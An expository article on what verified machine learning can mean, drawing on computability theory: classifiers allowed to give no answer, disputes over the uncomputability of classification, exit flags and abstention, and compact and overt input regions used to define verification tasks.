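# What verified machine learning should mean: verification tasks for learned models and whether they can be computed

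## The question and the background it needs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For ordinary software, the property often follows from the program's task. A program that sorts a list, for example, is correct if its output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Anyone with some training can write that condition as a formula, and a proof can then cover every possible list. In 1949 Alan Turing wrote such a proof for a program that computes factorials. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts how he broke the program into single instructions, proved a small lemma about each, and combined the lemmas to prove that the program always stops and returns the factorial of its input.

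A learned model rarely comes with a formula of this kind. For example, a program that should recognise cats in photographs takes an array of pixel values as input, and nobody can write down which arrays show a cat. Bollig (2026) adds in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that someone who could write this down would probably not need a neural network. Albarghouthi concludes that full correctness, of the sort Turing proved for factorials, is an unrealistic aim for such models.

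That leaves open which guarantees one could state instead for any type of learned model, and whether an algorithm could establish them even in principle. *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning* (Crook, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) addresses both questions. Its answers draw on verification, machine learning and the theory of computation with real numbers, and are hard to judge without some background in each.

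### Verification claims and tests

A verification claim has four parts: a set of inputs, a model, a property that the model's outputs should have on those inputs, and a proof or procedure that establishes the property. Albarghouthi writes the first three as a precondition on the inputs, a call to the model, and a postcondition on the result. Let c be a picture of a handwritten digit, made of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The precondition |x − c| ≤ 0.1 allows every picture x in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in c by more than 0.1. The model runs on x and on c, and the postcondition requires the same answer for both. A picture x that meets the precondition but not the postcondition is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the claim. The claim does not depend on which digit c shows, so one can state it without solving the problem the model was built for.

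Testing, by contrast, means running the model on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they should be. This may find a counterexample, which is often all anyone needs. But the precondition above admits infinitely many pictures, so no finite number of runs can cover them all. Even if each pixel is rounded to one of 256 grey levels, as in an ordinary image file, at least 26 levels lie within the permitted distance for every pixel, and the claim still covers more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ pictures.

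For some applications, researchers can state more specific properties. Albarghouthi describes a neural network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring five possible actions and taking the one with the lowest score. Researchers verified, among other properties, that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and moving slowly and the aircraft is moving fast. Even this falls short of what a pilot would want to know, since another action might score lower still. Finding such properties takes someone who understands collision avoidance, and that person may miss cases. Albarghouthi and others in the field hold that specification is harder than verification.

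The fourth part of the claim, the proof or procedure, also comes in two forms. One is a proof of a single claim about a single model, which a mathematician might write by hand. The other is a general procedure that takes a model, a set of inputs and a property and returns a verdict. Verification needs the general procedure because a model changes whenever its makers retrain it. Whether such a procedure can exist is a question for computability theory.

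### Classifiers, training and adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that maps an input, usually a list of real numbers, to one of finitely many labels, such as the ten digits. Crook and colleagues call the labels colours and also allow a classifier to give no answer. A neural network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function such as max(0, x). The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. A support vector machine instead divides the input space in two with a flat surface, called a hyperplane, and assigns a different label to each side.

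Training determines the weights of a network or the position of a hyperplane. A learner is a procedure that takes a finite list of labelled examples and returns a classifier. The classifier need not reproduce every example's label, and often it should not, since some labels may be wrong.

An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that the classifier labels differently. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Crook and colleagues cite an experiment on dashboard photographs of traffic lights in which altering a single pixel was enough to change a network's answer. Anyone who makes a claim about adversarial examples has to choose how to measure the distance between inputs, since the definition depends on which inputs count as close.

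### Decidable and semidecidable questions

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. The standard formal model is the Turing machine, which has no limit on time or memory. If no Turing machine can solve a problem, no ordinary computer can either.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer. It is semidecidable if some algorithm halts with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may otherwise run forever. Someone who has waited a week for an algorithm of the second kind cannot tell whether the answer is no or the algorithm needs more time.

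The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. It is semidecidable, because one can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops, but it is not decidable. Suppose some algorithm H always answered correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program p, uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text, and loops for ever if p halts but stops if p does not. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

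If a question and its negation are both semidecidable, the question is decidable, because we can run both procedures side by side until one of them halts. Since halting is semidecidable but undecidable, "this program never stops" is not even semidecidable. Semidecidability only guarantees that we can confirm one of the two answers, so for any verification task it matters whether we can confirm the presence of a fault or its absence.

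### Computing with real numbers

The theory so far concerns finite inputs such as program texts. The mathematics of machine learning treats a learned model's inputs and weights as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, although deployed software rounds them to floating-point numbers of fixed length. Computable analysis studies what machines can do with real numbers when they receive them as increasingly accurate approximations.

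A name of a real number x is an infinite sequence of rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … with |qₙ − x| < 2⁻ⁿ for every n. A program computes a function f if, given any name of x, it produces a name of f(x). The idea goes back to Émile Borel, who in 1912 called a number computable if one can obtain a rational number within 1/n of it for any n. Turing's 1936 paper instead defined computable numbers by their binary digits, but he amended the definition a year later. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) explains why approximations work better than digits. Suppose the approximations to a number begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and stay there for a long time. The first binary digit is 0 if the number lies slightly below 1/2, and 1 if it lies slightly above. A machine may therefore wait forever before it can print the digit, although it can print 1/2 as an approximation and continue.

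*Computing over the Reals* (Braverman and Cook, 2008) shows how to compute the exponential function eˣ for x between −1 and 1. To get eˣ with error below 2⁻ⁿ, for n at least 4, it is enough to add the first n + 1 terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …. Leaving out the remaining terms causes an error below 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. Replacing x with a rational number within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾ of it adds an error below 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, and the rounding error in the arithmetic can also be kept below 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. The total error is therefore less than 2⁻ⁿ. For an answer accurate to about a thousandth (n = 10), the machine needs eleven terms and an approximation of x accurate to 1/16,384, not the exact value of x.

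The same holds for every computable function, because a program that has printed something has taken finitely many steps and so has read only finitely many entries of its input. It follows that every computable function on the real numbers is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as one likes. Borel had already stated this result.

To prove this, take a program that computes f, and a name of x that is twice as accurate as the definition requires, so that |qᵢ − x| < 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ for every i. Run the program on this name to compute f(x) with error below 2⁻ⁿ. It prints a rational number y after reading the entries q₀ to qₘ, for some m. Now let x′ be any number within 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ of x. For each i up to m, the distance between qᵢ and x′ is less than 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, which is at most 2⁻ⁱ. So the entries q₀ to qₘ also begin a name of x′. Given that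 name, the program reads the same entries and prints the same y. Therefore y is within 2⁻ⁿ of both f(x) and f(x′), so these values differ by less than 2 · 2⁻ⁿ.

More speed or memory would not help, and neither would a device that solved the halting problem, because the program lacks information about x. The converse of the theorem fails. Every constant function is continuous, yet Braverman and Cook give a constant that no program can approximate to arbitrary precision. Its digits encode which equations in whole numbers have solutions, which is an undecidable question.

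Continuity rules out a common programming operation, testing whether a number equals zero. Suppose a program decides whether x = 0 and receives the name 0, 0, 0, … as input. It must answer "yes" after reading finitely many zeros, say q₀ to qₘ. But the number 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ also has a name that begins with these zeros, and the program answers "yes" on that name too, which is wrong. So no program can decide, or even semidecide, whether x = 0.

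Confirming that x ≠ 0 is easier. A program can read the name until it finds an entry with |qₙ| ≥ 2⁻ⁿ. Since x lies strictly within 2⁻ⁿ of qₙ, it cannot be zero. If x is not zero, the program will find such an entry by the time 2 · 2⁻ⁿ is smaller than |x|. For x = 0.001, this happens by n = 11 at the latest. If x is zero, the search never ends. Inequality with zero is therefore semidecidable, and equality with zero is not. Applying the argument to x − y extends this result to any two real numbers x and y.

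Even an algorithm that can read the code of the program producing a number, and not just its output, cannot always decide whether the number is zero, as H. Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s. Given any program p, let qₙ = 0 as long as p has not halted within n steps, and qₙ = 2⁻ᵏ from then on if p halts at step k. These entries form a name of 2⁻ᵏ if p halts and of 0 if it does not. An algorithm that could tell from the code whether the number is zero would therefore solve the halting problem.

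A more serious objection is that this model of computation makes some simple-looking functions uncomputable. One example is the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, which is uncomputable because it is discontinuous. Braverman and Cook grant the point. In a rival model, due to Blum, Shub and Smale, a machine stores real numbers exactly and compares them in a single step, so testing whether x = 0 is trivial by assumption. But in that model eˣ is not computable, and no program can decide whether a point lies on the curve y = eˣ, even though any computer can draw it. This is a serious drawback for machine learning, because several of the functions used to build neural networks contain the exponential. The model also seems the wrong idealisation for measured data, which have limited precision.

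The approximation model has its own drawback, which affects classifiers directly. In Bollig's definition, a tie between the two highest scores goes to the label with the lower number, while Albarghouthi assumes that ties do not occur. If the scores are real numbers known by approximation, a program can confirm that one score exceeds another but never that they are equal, so it cannot apply the tie-breaking rule. Continuity also rules out such classifiers, because programs in this model can compute only continuous functions, and a classifier on the real line that labels every input and uses more than one label must jump somewhere.

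### Aims and limits of the main paper

Tonicha Crook, Jay Morgan, Arno Pauly and Markus Roggenbach wrote the 2021 preprint while they were all at Swansea University. They wrote it because they found wide agreement that verified machine learning is desirable, but much less agreement on "what verified machine learning should mean exactly". Crook and colleagues (2023) published a revised version under the same title in the Springer volume *Recent Trends in Algebraic Development Techniques*. They describe the work as the first to formalise classifiers and learners in computable analysis.

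Their proposal starts with questions that need no such specification. Even if no formula relates pictures to the label "cat", one can ask whether a classifier ever outputs a certain label on a given region of inputs, whether it is constant on that region, or whether two nearby points receive different labels. None of these questions refers to layers, weights or hyperplanes. The definitions and proofs are model-agnostic, so they apply to neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. Crook and colleagues see the questions as building blocks for a future language in which engineers could specify properties of learned models. They work with real numbers throughout to avoid committing to an arbitrary grid of inputs, and they leave rounding to whoever implements a method.

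The main results state that such tasks are computable, meaning that any answer the procedure returns is correct, though it may not always return one. For example, Crook and colleagues prove that a procedure can test whether a classifier is constant on a region. It returns 1 if every point of the region receives the same label and 0 if two points receive different labels. If the classifier leaves some points unlabelled and uses only one label on the rest, the procedure runs forever. The region must also be in a suitable form, technically called compact and overt. Continuity limits what any procedure can decide, so it is unreasonable to expect a definite answer every time.

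Crook and colleagues do not intend their procedures for implementation and make no claims about running time. A procedure could satisfy their theorems even if it took longer than the age of the universe to confirm that one small network is constant on one small region. They are more open about both limits in their 2021 preprint than in the published version. There they acknowledge that useful verification algorithms will have to exploit the specifics of each type of model, which a model-agnostic theory leaves out, and that efficiency will be crucial for practical relevance.

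## Classifiers that may give no answer

Crook and colleagues let a classifier give no answer, so that it can use several labels on the real line without jumping between them. Other researchers require an answer for every input and conclude that classification is in general not computable. Both groups rely on the same fact about boundaries between labels, but they disagree about whether a classifier must always answer.

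### The output space and the definition

Crook and colleagues write k⊥ for the set of possible outputs. It contains the k labels 0, 1, …, k − 1 and one more element, ⊥ (read "bottom"), which stands for no answer. As with real numbers, a machine delivers an output by writing an infinite sequence, called a name. The only name of ⊥ is 0, 0, 0, … without end. A name of label ℓ consists of any finite number of zeros, then a 1, then ℓ, then zeros for ever. (In print the 1 appears ℓ times instead. That must be a slip, because label 0 would then share its name with ⊥.)

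A represented space is a set together with such a rule for names. In this space, a leading zero means only that the machine is still working. Label 2 might be output as 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, …, and even after a million zeros, an observer cannot tell whether a 1 will follow. Once the 1 and the label have appeared, the machine cannot change them.

A classifier is a continuous function from a represented space of inputs to k⊥. Continuity means that for each label ℓ, the set of inputs with that label is open. On the real line or in the space of pictures, every input labelled ℓ therefore has a small ball around it in which all inputs are labelled ℓ. This is because a machine has read only finitely many approximations of the input when it prints a label. An input with no answer can have labelled inputs arbitrarily close to it, because the machine can still print a label after any finite run of zeros.

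The definition uses "continuous" rather than "computable", so the theory also covers classifiers that no program can compute unaided. For example, a classifier might compare its input with a threshold that no program can approximate. A program can still compute this classifier if it receives approximations of both the threshold and the input. Any classifier that somebody wants to deploy, however, will be computable.

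### A support vector machine and a neural network

For a support vector machine with the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, classifying x means finding the sign of s = w·x + b. Once an approximation shows that s is not zero, the classifier answers 0 or 1 according to the sign. If the hyperplane is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, the point (0.3, 0.7001) gives s = 0.0001, and an approximation with error below 2⁻¹⁵ is enough to find the sign. For the point (0.3, 0.7), s is 0, so the classifier writes zeros forever without giving an answer. Points closer to the line take longer to classify, and no fixed time limit is enough for every point off the line.

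For a neural network, Crook and colleagues assume class scores that behave like probabilities and add up to 1. The classifier gives a label when that label's score exceeds a fixed threshold p of at least 0.5. Two scores cannot both exceed one half, so at most one label qualifies. With p = 0.5 and scores of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, this classifier never answers, whereas a network that takes the highest score would choose the first label. The support vector machine gives no answer only on a thin surface, but here a whole region of inputs can go unanswered, and it grows as p rises. The definition also allows a classifier that answers as soon as it has confirmed that one score exceeds all the others, in which case only ties would go unanswered.

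### Why some input must go unanswered

A space is connected if it is not the union of two disjoint, non-empty open sets. The real line is connected, and so is the set of all pictures with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier on a connected space answers every input. Let U be the set of inputs with one label that it uses, and V the set of inputs with any other label. Both sets are open, since V is a union of finitely many open sets. They are disjoint and together contain every input, so one of them must be empty because the space is connected. U is not empty, so V is, and the classifier gives every input the same label.

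A computable digit recogniser that works on real-valued pictures and uses at least two digits must therefore give no answer for some picture. For example, suppose it labels picture a as 3 and picture b as 8. The pictures (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1, fade from a to b and form a connected set, so the classifier gives no answer for at least one value of t.

A classifier that always answers is still constant if "unsure" is added as one more label, because the same proof applies to k + 1 labels. Crook and colleagues note in their preprint that one can instead add a label for inputs whose scores all lie strictly below the threshold p. The scores 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 then lead to "unsure" in finite time. This label can reduce the set of inputs that get no answer, but inputs whose highest score is exactly p still get none.

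The preprint also questions whether anybody should want this label, using an example that the published version omits. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, and someone damages a picture of a cat step by step with random rotations, shears and changed pixels. If "unsure" were a definite class, there would be an exact, computable point at which the picture stopped showing a cat. That seems the wrong way to treat a vague concept. This argument is weaker than the proof, because the definition with ⊥ also implies that there is a first picture in the series that does not receive the label "cat", although there may be no procedure that can identify it.

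### Classification as a non-computable problem

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, start from the true classification instead of a model. For them a classification problem is a function f that assigns one of the classes 1, …, C to every point of a domain D. They ask whether a machine can reproduce f exactly on all computable points of D, meaning those whose approximations some program can generate. The machine may not leave any of them unanswered. If no machine can do it, they speak of a "Type 1 failure" of computability. (A "Type 2 failure" concerns learning a solution from data.)

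Their basic result is that f is computable in this sense if and only if each class is semidecidable within D. Given a machine for f, we can confirm that x belongs to class i by running the machine and waiting for the answer i. Conversely, given a semidecision procedure for each class, we can run all C of them in parallel on x. Since x belongs to exactly one class, only the procedure for that class halts. Each class is therefore also decidable within D. On a domain such as the open interval (0, 1), or its higher-dimensional counterpart, f can be computable in this sense only if it is constant.

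The conclusion of the last step is correct, but Boche and colleagues justify it by calling the computable points of such a domain a connected set, which they are not. Any uncomputable number in the interval splits its computable points into those below it and those above it, and both parts are open. The conclusion can instead be proved by bisection. Suppose a machine labels all computable points of (0, 1) and uses two different labels. Each label holds on a small interval around any point that has it, so there are two rational points with different labels. A program can label their midpoint, keep a half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. The halves shrink to a point c, which is therefore computable. The machine must label c after reading finitely many approximations, so it gives the same label to every rational point close enough to c. But the ends of the later intervals are that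 close and have different labels, which is a contradiction.

In many applications, a safe model should recognise inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as distorted pictures or new kinds of objects. Boche and colleagues model this requirement with an additional class C + 1 on a larger, connected domain, and observe that the same obstacle makes the enlarged problem non-computable. For example, if class 1 is the interval (0, 1) and class 2 is the interval (2, 3), comparing an input with 1.5 determines its class. If the domain is extended to (0, 3) and everything from 1 to 2 forms a third class, only the inputs 1 and 2 cause difficulty. A classifier with values in k⊥ can give no answer at those two points and the correct label everywhere else.

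### Whether classes need a gap between them

Boche and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that f is not computable if two of its classes lie at distance zero from each other. For a counterexample, let D consist of the intervals (0, 1) and (1, 2), with one class on each. The distance between the classes is zero because the points 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n belong to different classes and get arbitrarily close as n grows. Yet a machine can classify every input by comparing it with 1, and the comparison always halts because 1 does not belong to D. The claim appears in the preprint by Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) and again in the journal version.

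The test needs the stronger premise that some computable point of D in one class is a limit of computable points of D in another class. The machine then has to label that point after finitely many approximations, so it gives the same label to nearby points of the other class, for which the label is wrong.

This correction matters to the whole dispute because it shows that the obstacle is the presence in the domain of points where classes meet. Classes can come arbitrarily close to each other if the domain excludes those points. For example, a machine can sort the numbers in the interval (0, 2) into those below 1 and those above if 1 is removed, but no machine can do so if 1 is kept and assigned to either class. Crook and colleagues keep the point and give it the value ⊥.

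A gap can matter when the machine receives the classes in a less convenient form. In *Turing Meets Machine Learning*, Boche, Böck and colleagues (2023) study how to separate the supports of two smooth functions, as a simple model of a support vector machine. The support of a function is the set where it is not zero, together with the boundary of that set. The paper's main result is in its subtitle, "Uncomputability of Zero-Error Classifiers".

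The difficulty appears at the edge of a support, where the function is zero, so evaluating it does not confirm that the point is in the support. If the machine were given a positive lower bound δ on the distance between the two supports, it could classify a point x in either one by searching within δ/2 of x for a point where one of the functions is not zero. Only the support that contains x has points that close, so the search would give the correct class. It therefore matters whether a machine can compute the distance between two separated supports. *Turing Meets Machine Learning* examines the computability of that distance and of the separating hyperplanes.

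### Can a system know when it is wrong?

If a machine cannot reproduce f on every input, a warning on the inputs where it fails would still be useful. Let g be a computable function that approximates f. An exit flag is a second program that reports, for each input x, whether g(x) is within a tolerance ε of f(x). If f labels classes with whole numbers and ε is less than one half, a positive report means that rounding g(x) gives the correct class.

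Boche and colleagues prove that such a program exists if and only if the set of inputs where g is accurate is decidable. On a connected domain, only the whole domain and the empty set are decidable. They conclude that an approximation with a working exit flag exists only if some machine can approximate f to within ε everywhere, which would make the flag unnecessary. This conclusion also requires g to be accurate for at least one input. If g returns 7 for every input while f takes only the values 1 and 2, a program that always reports failure is a correct but useless exit flag.

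Boche and Pohl (2022) had already proved a related result in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*. They consider functions whose derivative at 0 may or may not be computable. No machine that always halts can determine, for every such function, whether the derivative is computable.

Boche and colleagues relate these results to the question of whether autonomous systems "know when they don't know". Their example is a self-driving car that can ask a human for help. Nobody can guarantee that it will ask whenever computability limits its performance. They add that it is unclear how much non-computability limits performance in practice. Their 2024 preprint had made the stronger claim that the hoped-for algorithms "can not be realized on digital hardware". The later wording fits the theorem better, because the theorem rules out only a flag that gives a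 verdict on every input.

A flag that can only confirm success exists whenever the set of inputs where g is accurate is semidecidable, which is often the case. For example, g(x) = (2/π) arctan x approximates the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. With ε = 0.1, a machine can confirm that g is accurate whenever |x| is above about 6.32. Using arctan(1000x) instead lowers this bound to about 0.0063, but no choice of g lowers it to zero.

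A machine can combine such a flag with the approximation by computing g(x), waiting until the flag confirms it, and only then rounding to −1 or 1. This procedure never gives a wrong label and sometimes gives none, so it is a classifier in the sense of Crook and colleagues. The exit-flag theorem rules out a complete report on a model's errors, but it allows a model that gives only confirmed answers.

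### What the two sides ask of a classifier

Boche and colleagues comment on the conflict, saying that Crook and colleagues ask whether formal verification is possible given a computable classification setting, and that this ideal scenario "may not always be achievable". Their description of the question is fair. The scenario is unachievable on a connected domain if the machine must agree with a true classification at every point, including the boundary, but every support vector machine and every network with computable scores achieves it if the machine may leave the boundary unanswered.

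Like Crook and colleagues, Boche and colleagues trace the failure to the final step, which turns continuous scores into one of finitely many classes. A neural network with a computable activation function and computable weights has computable scores. The two groups' theorems don't contradict each other, apart from the distance test, which is false for independent reasons.

The definition with ⊥ seems better for verification. We verify a trained model, which is a program however its inputs should truly be classified. Nobody can write down an exact classification of all pictures anyway, including those that only just show a cat. The negative results still rule out a guarantee that a model agrees everywhere with a true classification that has sharp boundaries.

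The definition with ⊥ also has a drawback, because a classifier that never answers satisfies it. A claim that a classifier gives no wrong labels therefore means little unless we also know which inputs it answers on. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, makes the same point about question-answering systems that may abstain, and asks how many questions such a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly.

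### The objection that silence is no refusal

Crook and colleagues say that no answer can mean an algorithm that fails to terminate, "rather than an explicit refusal to select a class". One may reasonably object that this is no use to an engineer, who needs the refusal. A classifier that writes zeros for ever never signals that it has no answer, so a car's computer could not use it to decide when to hand control to the driver.

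Imamura shows that the difference remains even when inputs are whole numbers and continuity plays no part. There are disjoint semidecidable sets A and B that no decidable set separates, meaning that no decidable set contains all of A and nothing of B. One example is the statements provable in a suitable formal theory of arithmetic and those refutable in it. A procedure that may run for ever can output "yes" on all of A and "no" on all of B by running both semidecision procedures side by side. A procedure that always halts with "yes", "no" or "abstain" cannot do this, because the inputs on which it outputs "yes" would form a decidable set separating A from B. Requiring a classifier to abstain instead of running for ever therefore means losing some correct answers.

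The simplest reply is to set a time limit and accept that loss. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) analyse an example in which a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, with dose rates a₁ and a₂ per second, in the shortest total time. Using only the treatment with the higher rate is optimal; with rates of 1/10 and 1/2, this takes two seconds. If the rates are equal, any division of the time is optimal. The system receives each rate as a program that prints approximations to it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system given the problem and a time limit of M minutes can, within that time, either give a correct answer with an explanation or say "I don't know". If the rates differ, it answers once M is large enough, and if they are equal, it always says "I don't know". They also prove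 that no system can do the same without M, because it would have to find out by itself whether two real numbers are equal.

With a time limit, the system always halts and can still use several labels on a connected domain. This doesn't contradict the theorem about connected domains, because the output now depends on the approximations the system receives as well as on the input. Suppose a machine tests the sign of x = 0.001 and gives up after the approximation q₁₀, whose error is below 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. If every approximation it receives is 0.001, q₁₀ is large enough to confirm that x is positive, and the machine answers "positive". If it receives zeros up to q₉ and then 0.0005, all of which are permissible, it gives up and answers "unsure".

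Brauße, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics, Logic, and Verification of Exact Real Computation*, accept this dependence in a programming language for real numbers. In their language, the ordinary comparison x > y returns nothing when x = y, which they distinguish from returning "unknown". A programmer can instead write a soft comparison, which tests x > y − ε and y > x − ε in parallel, for some positive ε, and returns one that it has confirmed. At least one is true, so the soft comparison always halts. When both are true, the result may depend on the approximations supplied.

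Crook and colleagues offer a second reply, which is closer to existing software. A program that computes with floating-point numbers can track its rounding errors. If the errors grow too large to tell which side of the hyperplane an input lies on, the program reports that it cannot classify the input at the available accuracy. Crook and colleagues count this report as ⊥. Their formal definition excludes explicit refusals like this one, but treating the report as no answer is safe because it discards some information but never turns a refusal into a label.

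In some systems, nobody needs to detect that the classifier has given no answer. Crook and colleagues describe an automated stock trader with the labels "buy" and "sell", in which ⊥ means that the system keeps its current position, as it can do while the computation continues. A car approaching a junction has no harmless default like this, so its designers need to set a deadline for the answer.

These replies make the classifier usable, because every label it does give is still a correct report of the underlying computation. But "unsure" after a deadline has no single meaning, since the input may lie on the boundary or near it, or the approximations may be poor. An engineer might want to prove that a model gives no answer on any picture taken in thick fog. No general procedure can confirm this from the classifier's behaviour, because a label could still appear however long the procedure waits.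 It can only hope to confirm statements about the labels that appear across a whole region of inputs.

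## Regions of inputs and four basic questions

Even a short interval contains infinitely many inputs, so no machine can run a classifier on each of them. A machine can still check some claims about all of them in finite time, because a single run of the classifier can determine the label of every input in an interval.

For example, let a classifier on [0, 1] give label 0 below 0.5, label 1 above 0.5, and no answer at 0.5. A program for it reads approximations q₀, q₁, q₂, … of the input, where qₙ has an error below 2⁻ⁿ. It prints 0 as soon as qₙ + 2⁻ⁿ ≤ 0.5, and 1 as soon as qₙ − 2⁻ⁿ ≥ 0.5. If every approximation is 0.35, the program prints 0 after reading q₃, because 0.35 + 0.125 = 0.475. The four values it has read could be the first four approximations of any number within 0.125 of 0.35, so this one run proves that every input between 0.225 and 0.475 has label 0.

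Whether a machine can check a whole region by combining such runs depends on the region and on how it is represented in the machine's input.

### Names and confirmation

A represented space is a set X with a rule for naming its elements by infinite sequences. Every element must have at least one name, but some sequences may not name any element. Examples include the real numbers, the set of pictures with 784 real-valued pixels, and the output space k⊥.

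A verification procedure takes a classifier as part of its input, so classifiers must have names too. Pauly (2012), in *On the topological aspects of the theory of represented spaces*, names a continuous function f by a program together with an infinite sequence of extra data that the program can read. For a neural network, the extra data could be approximations of the weights. A single universal machine can then compute f(x) from a name of f and a name of x. With these names, the continuous functions from X to Y form a represented space, written C(X, Y), so the space of classifiers is C(X, k⊥).

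The simplest output space for verification is Sierpiński space, written S. It has two elements, ⊤ for "confirmed" and ⊥ for "never confirmed". The sequence 0, 0, 0, … names ⊥, and every other sequence names ⊤. A question about elements of X is semidecidable exactly when a machine can compute the function from X to S that is ⊤ where the answer is yes and ⊥ where it is no.

A machine can compute "and" and "or" for two elements of S. It writes zeros until it has found a nonzero entry in both names (for "and") or in at least one of them (for "or"), and then writes a 1. It can also compute "or" for an infinite list by checking more and more entries of more and more names. It cannot compute "not", for the same reason that it cannot confirm that a real number is zero. It also cannot compute "and" for an infinite list, because at any time it has checked only finitely many items.

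We can avoid this last failure for claims about all inputs in an infinite region by using regions that a machine can search without going through their points one by one. The failure seems to rule out such claims because each one looks like an infinite "and".

### Open, compact and overt sets

A set U is open if a machine that has a name of U can confirm that a point lies in U. Formally, a name of U is a name of the function from X to S that is ⊤ on U and ⊥ elsewhere. On the real line, these are the usual open sets, the unions of open intervals.

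The definitions of compact and overt sets concern the name of a region A and what it lets a machine confirm about any open set U:

- If A is compact, a machine can confirm that every point of A lies in U.
- If A is overt, a machine can confirm that at least one point of A lies in U.

Crook (2024), in *Computable Analysis and Game Theory*, explains that the name of a compact set contains just enough information to recognise that an open set includes it, and the name of an overt set just enough to recognise that an open set meets it. A machine can have one kind of information without the other. Suppose it receives only better and better lower bounds for t, and the region is [0, t]. Once a bound exceeds 0.3, it can confirm that the region meets the interval (0.3, 0.5). But it can never confirm that the whole region lies below 0.5, because t may be larger than any bound so far. With only better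 and better upper bounds, it can confirm the second fact, when it holds, but never the first.

For the interval [0, 0.4], both kinds of information are easy to provide. Suppose a machine receives an open set U as a list of open intervals with rational endpoints. To confirm that U includes [0, 0.4], the machine checks whether the first interval covers it, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on. Each check compares finitely many rational numbers. By the Heine–Borel theorem, if the intervals together cover [0, 0.4], finitely many of them do, so the search succeeds whenever the claim is true.

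Pauly shows that compactness always comes down to finite covers in this sense. Suppose a machine confirms that a list of open sets U₀, U₁, U₂, … covers A. It has read only a finite part of the list by then, so its answer doesn't depend on the sets after some U_N. The sets up to U_N must already cover A. Otherwise, one could replace all later sets with the empty set, and the machine would wrongly confirm that the new list covers A.

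To confirm that U meets [0, 0.4], a machine can test in parallel whether each rational number in the interval belongs to U. If U contains any point of the interval, it also contains a rational one, and the machine will eventually find it. *Formalizing Hyperspaces and Operations on Subsets of Polish Spaces* (2024) explains that every set is overt in classical mathematics, and that the notion becomes non-trivial only when a machine must confirm that U meets the set.

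Regions in machine learning are often both compact and overt. Crook and colleagues note that closed balls in n-dimensional space are available as compact and overt sets. One such ball is the set of pictures in which no pixel differs from a given picture by more than 0.1. Users can also build new regions from old ones. The union of two compact sets is compact, and the union of two overt sets is overt. If g is a computable function, both properties also carry over from a region A to the set of all values g(x) with x in A, up to edge points that don't affect the confirmations. This is because, for any open set U, g maps every point of A into U exactly when A lies in the set of points that g maps into U, and that set is also open.

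For example, rotating a photograph by each angle between 0 and 10 degrees gives a set of pictures. If the pixel values depend continuously and computably on the angle, this set is a compact and overt region, because it consists of the values of a computable function on the interval [0, 10]. Describing the region does not require a formula in 784 variables.

No machine can always turn two overt sets into an overt intersection. Single points are overt, so a machine that did this could confirm that {x} and {y} have a point in common, which means confirming that x = y. That is impossible for real numbers. A user who defines a region by two conditions may therefore have to establish separately that the overlap is overt.

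### The quantifier facts

Let R be a semidecidable relation between points x of a space X and points y of a space Y. Two facts connect regions with logic:

- If A is a compact set in X, then "R(x, y) holds for all x in A" is a semidecidable statement about y.
- If A is an overt set in X, then "R(x, y) holds for some x in A" is a semidecidable statement about y.

Both proofs use the set U of points x for which R(x, y) holds, with y fixed. U is open because a machine can confirm R(x, y) for any x where it is true. The "for all" statement means that U includes A, which a machine can confirm because A is compact. The "for some" statement means that U meets A, which a machine can confirm because A is overt.

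Both results are semidecidable again, so one can apply the facts repeatedly. For example, if A is a compact set of road scenes and B is an overt set of camera settings, a machine can confirm that for every scene in A, some setting in B leads the classifier to report a red light. (Here the classifier takes a scene and a setting as input.)

Pauly also proves a converse. If some other way of naming regions makes "for all" preserve semidecidability, then a machine can extract a name of the region as a compact set. The same holds for "there exists" and overt sets, up to points on the edge of the region. Compactness and overtness are therefore exactly the conditions the two quantifiers require.

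### Four verification tasks

Crook and colleagues define four tasks. In the types below, **k** is the set of labels, V(X) the space of overt sets, K(X) the space of compact sets, and (V ∧ K)(X) the space of sets with both kinds of information. The output space 2⊥ contains 1, 0 and a value for no answer.

- existsValue: **k** × V(X) × C(X, k⊥) → S. Given a label n, a region A and a classifier f, it confirms that f(x) = n for at least one x in A.
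- forallValue: **k** × K(X) × C(X, k⊥) → S. It confirms that f(x) = n for every x in A.
- fixedValue: **k** × (V ∧ K)(X) × C(X, k⊥) → 2⊥. It returns 1 if f(x) = n for every x in A, and 0 if some x in A receives a label other than n. Otherwise it gives no answer.
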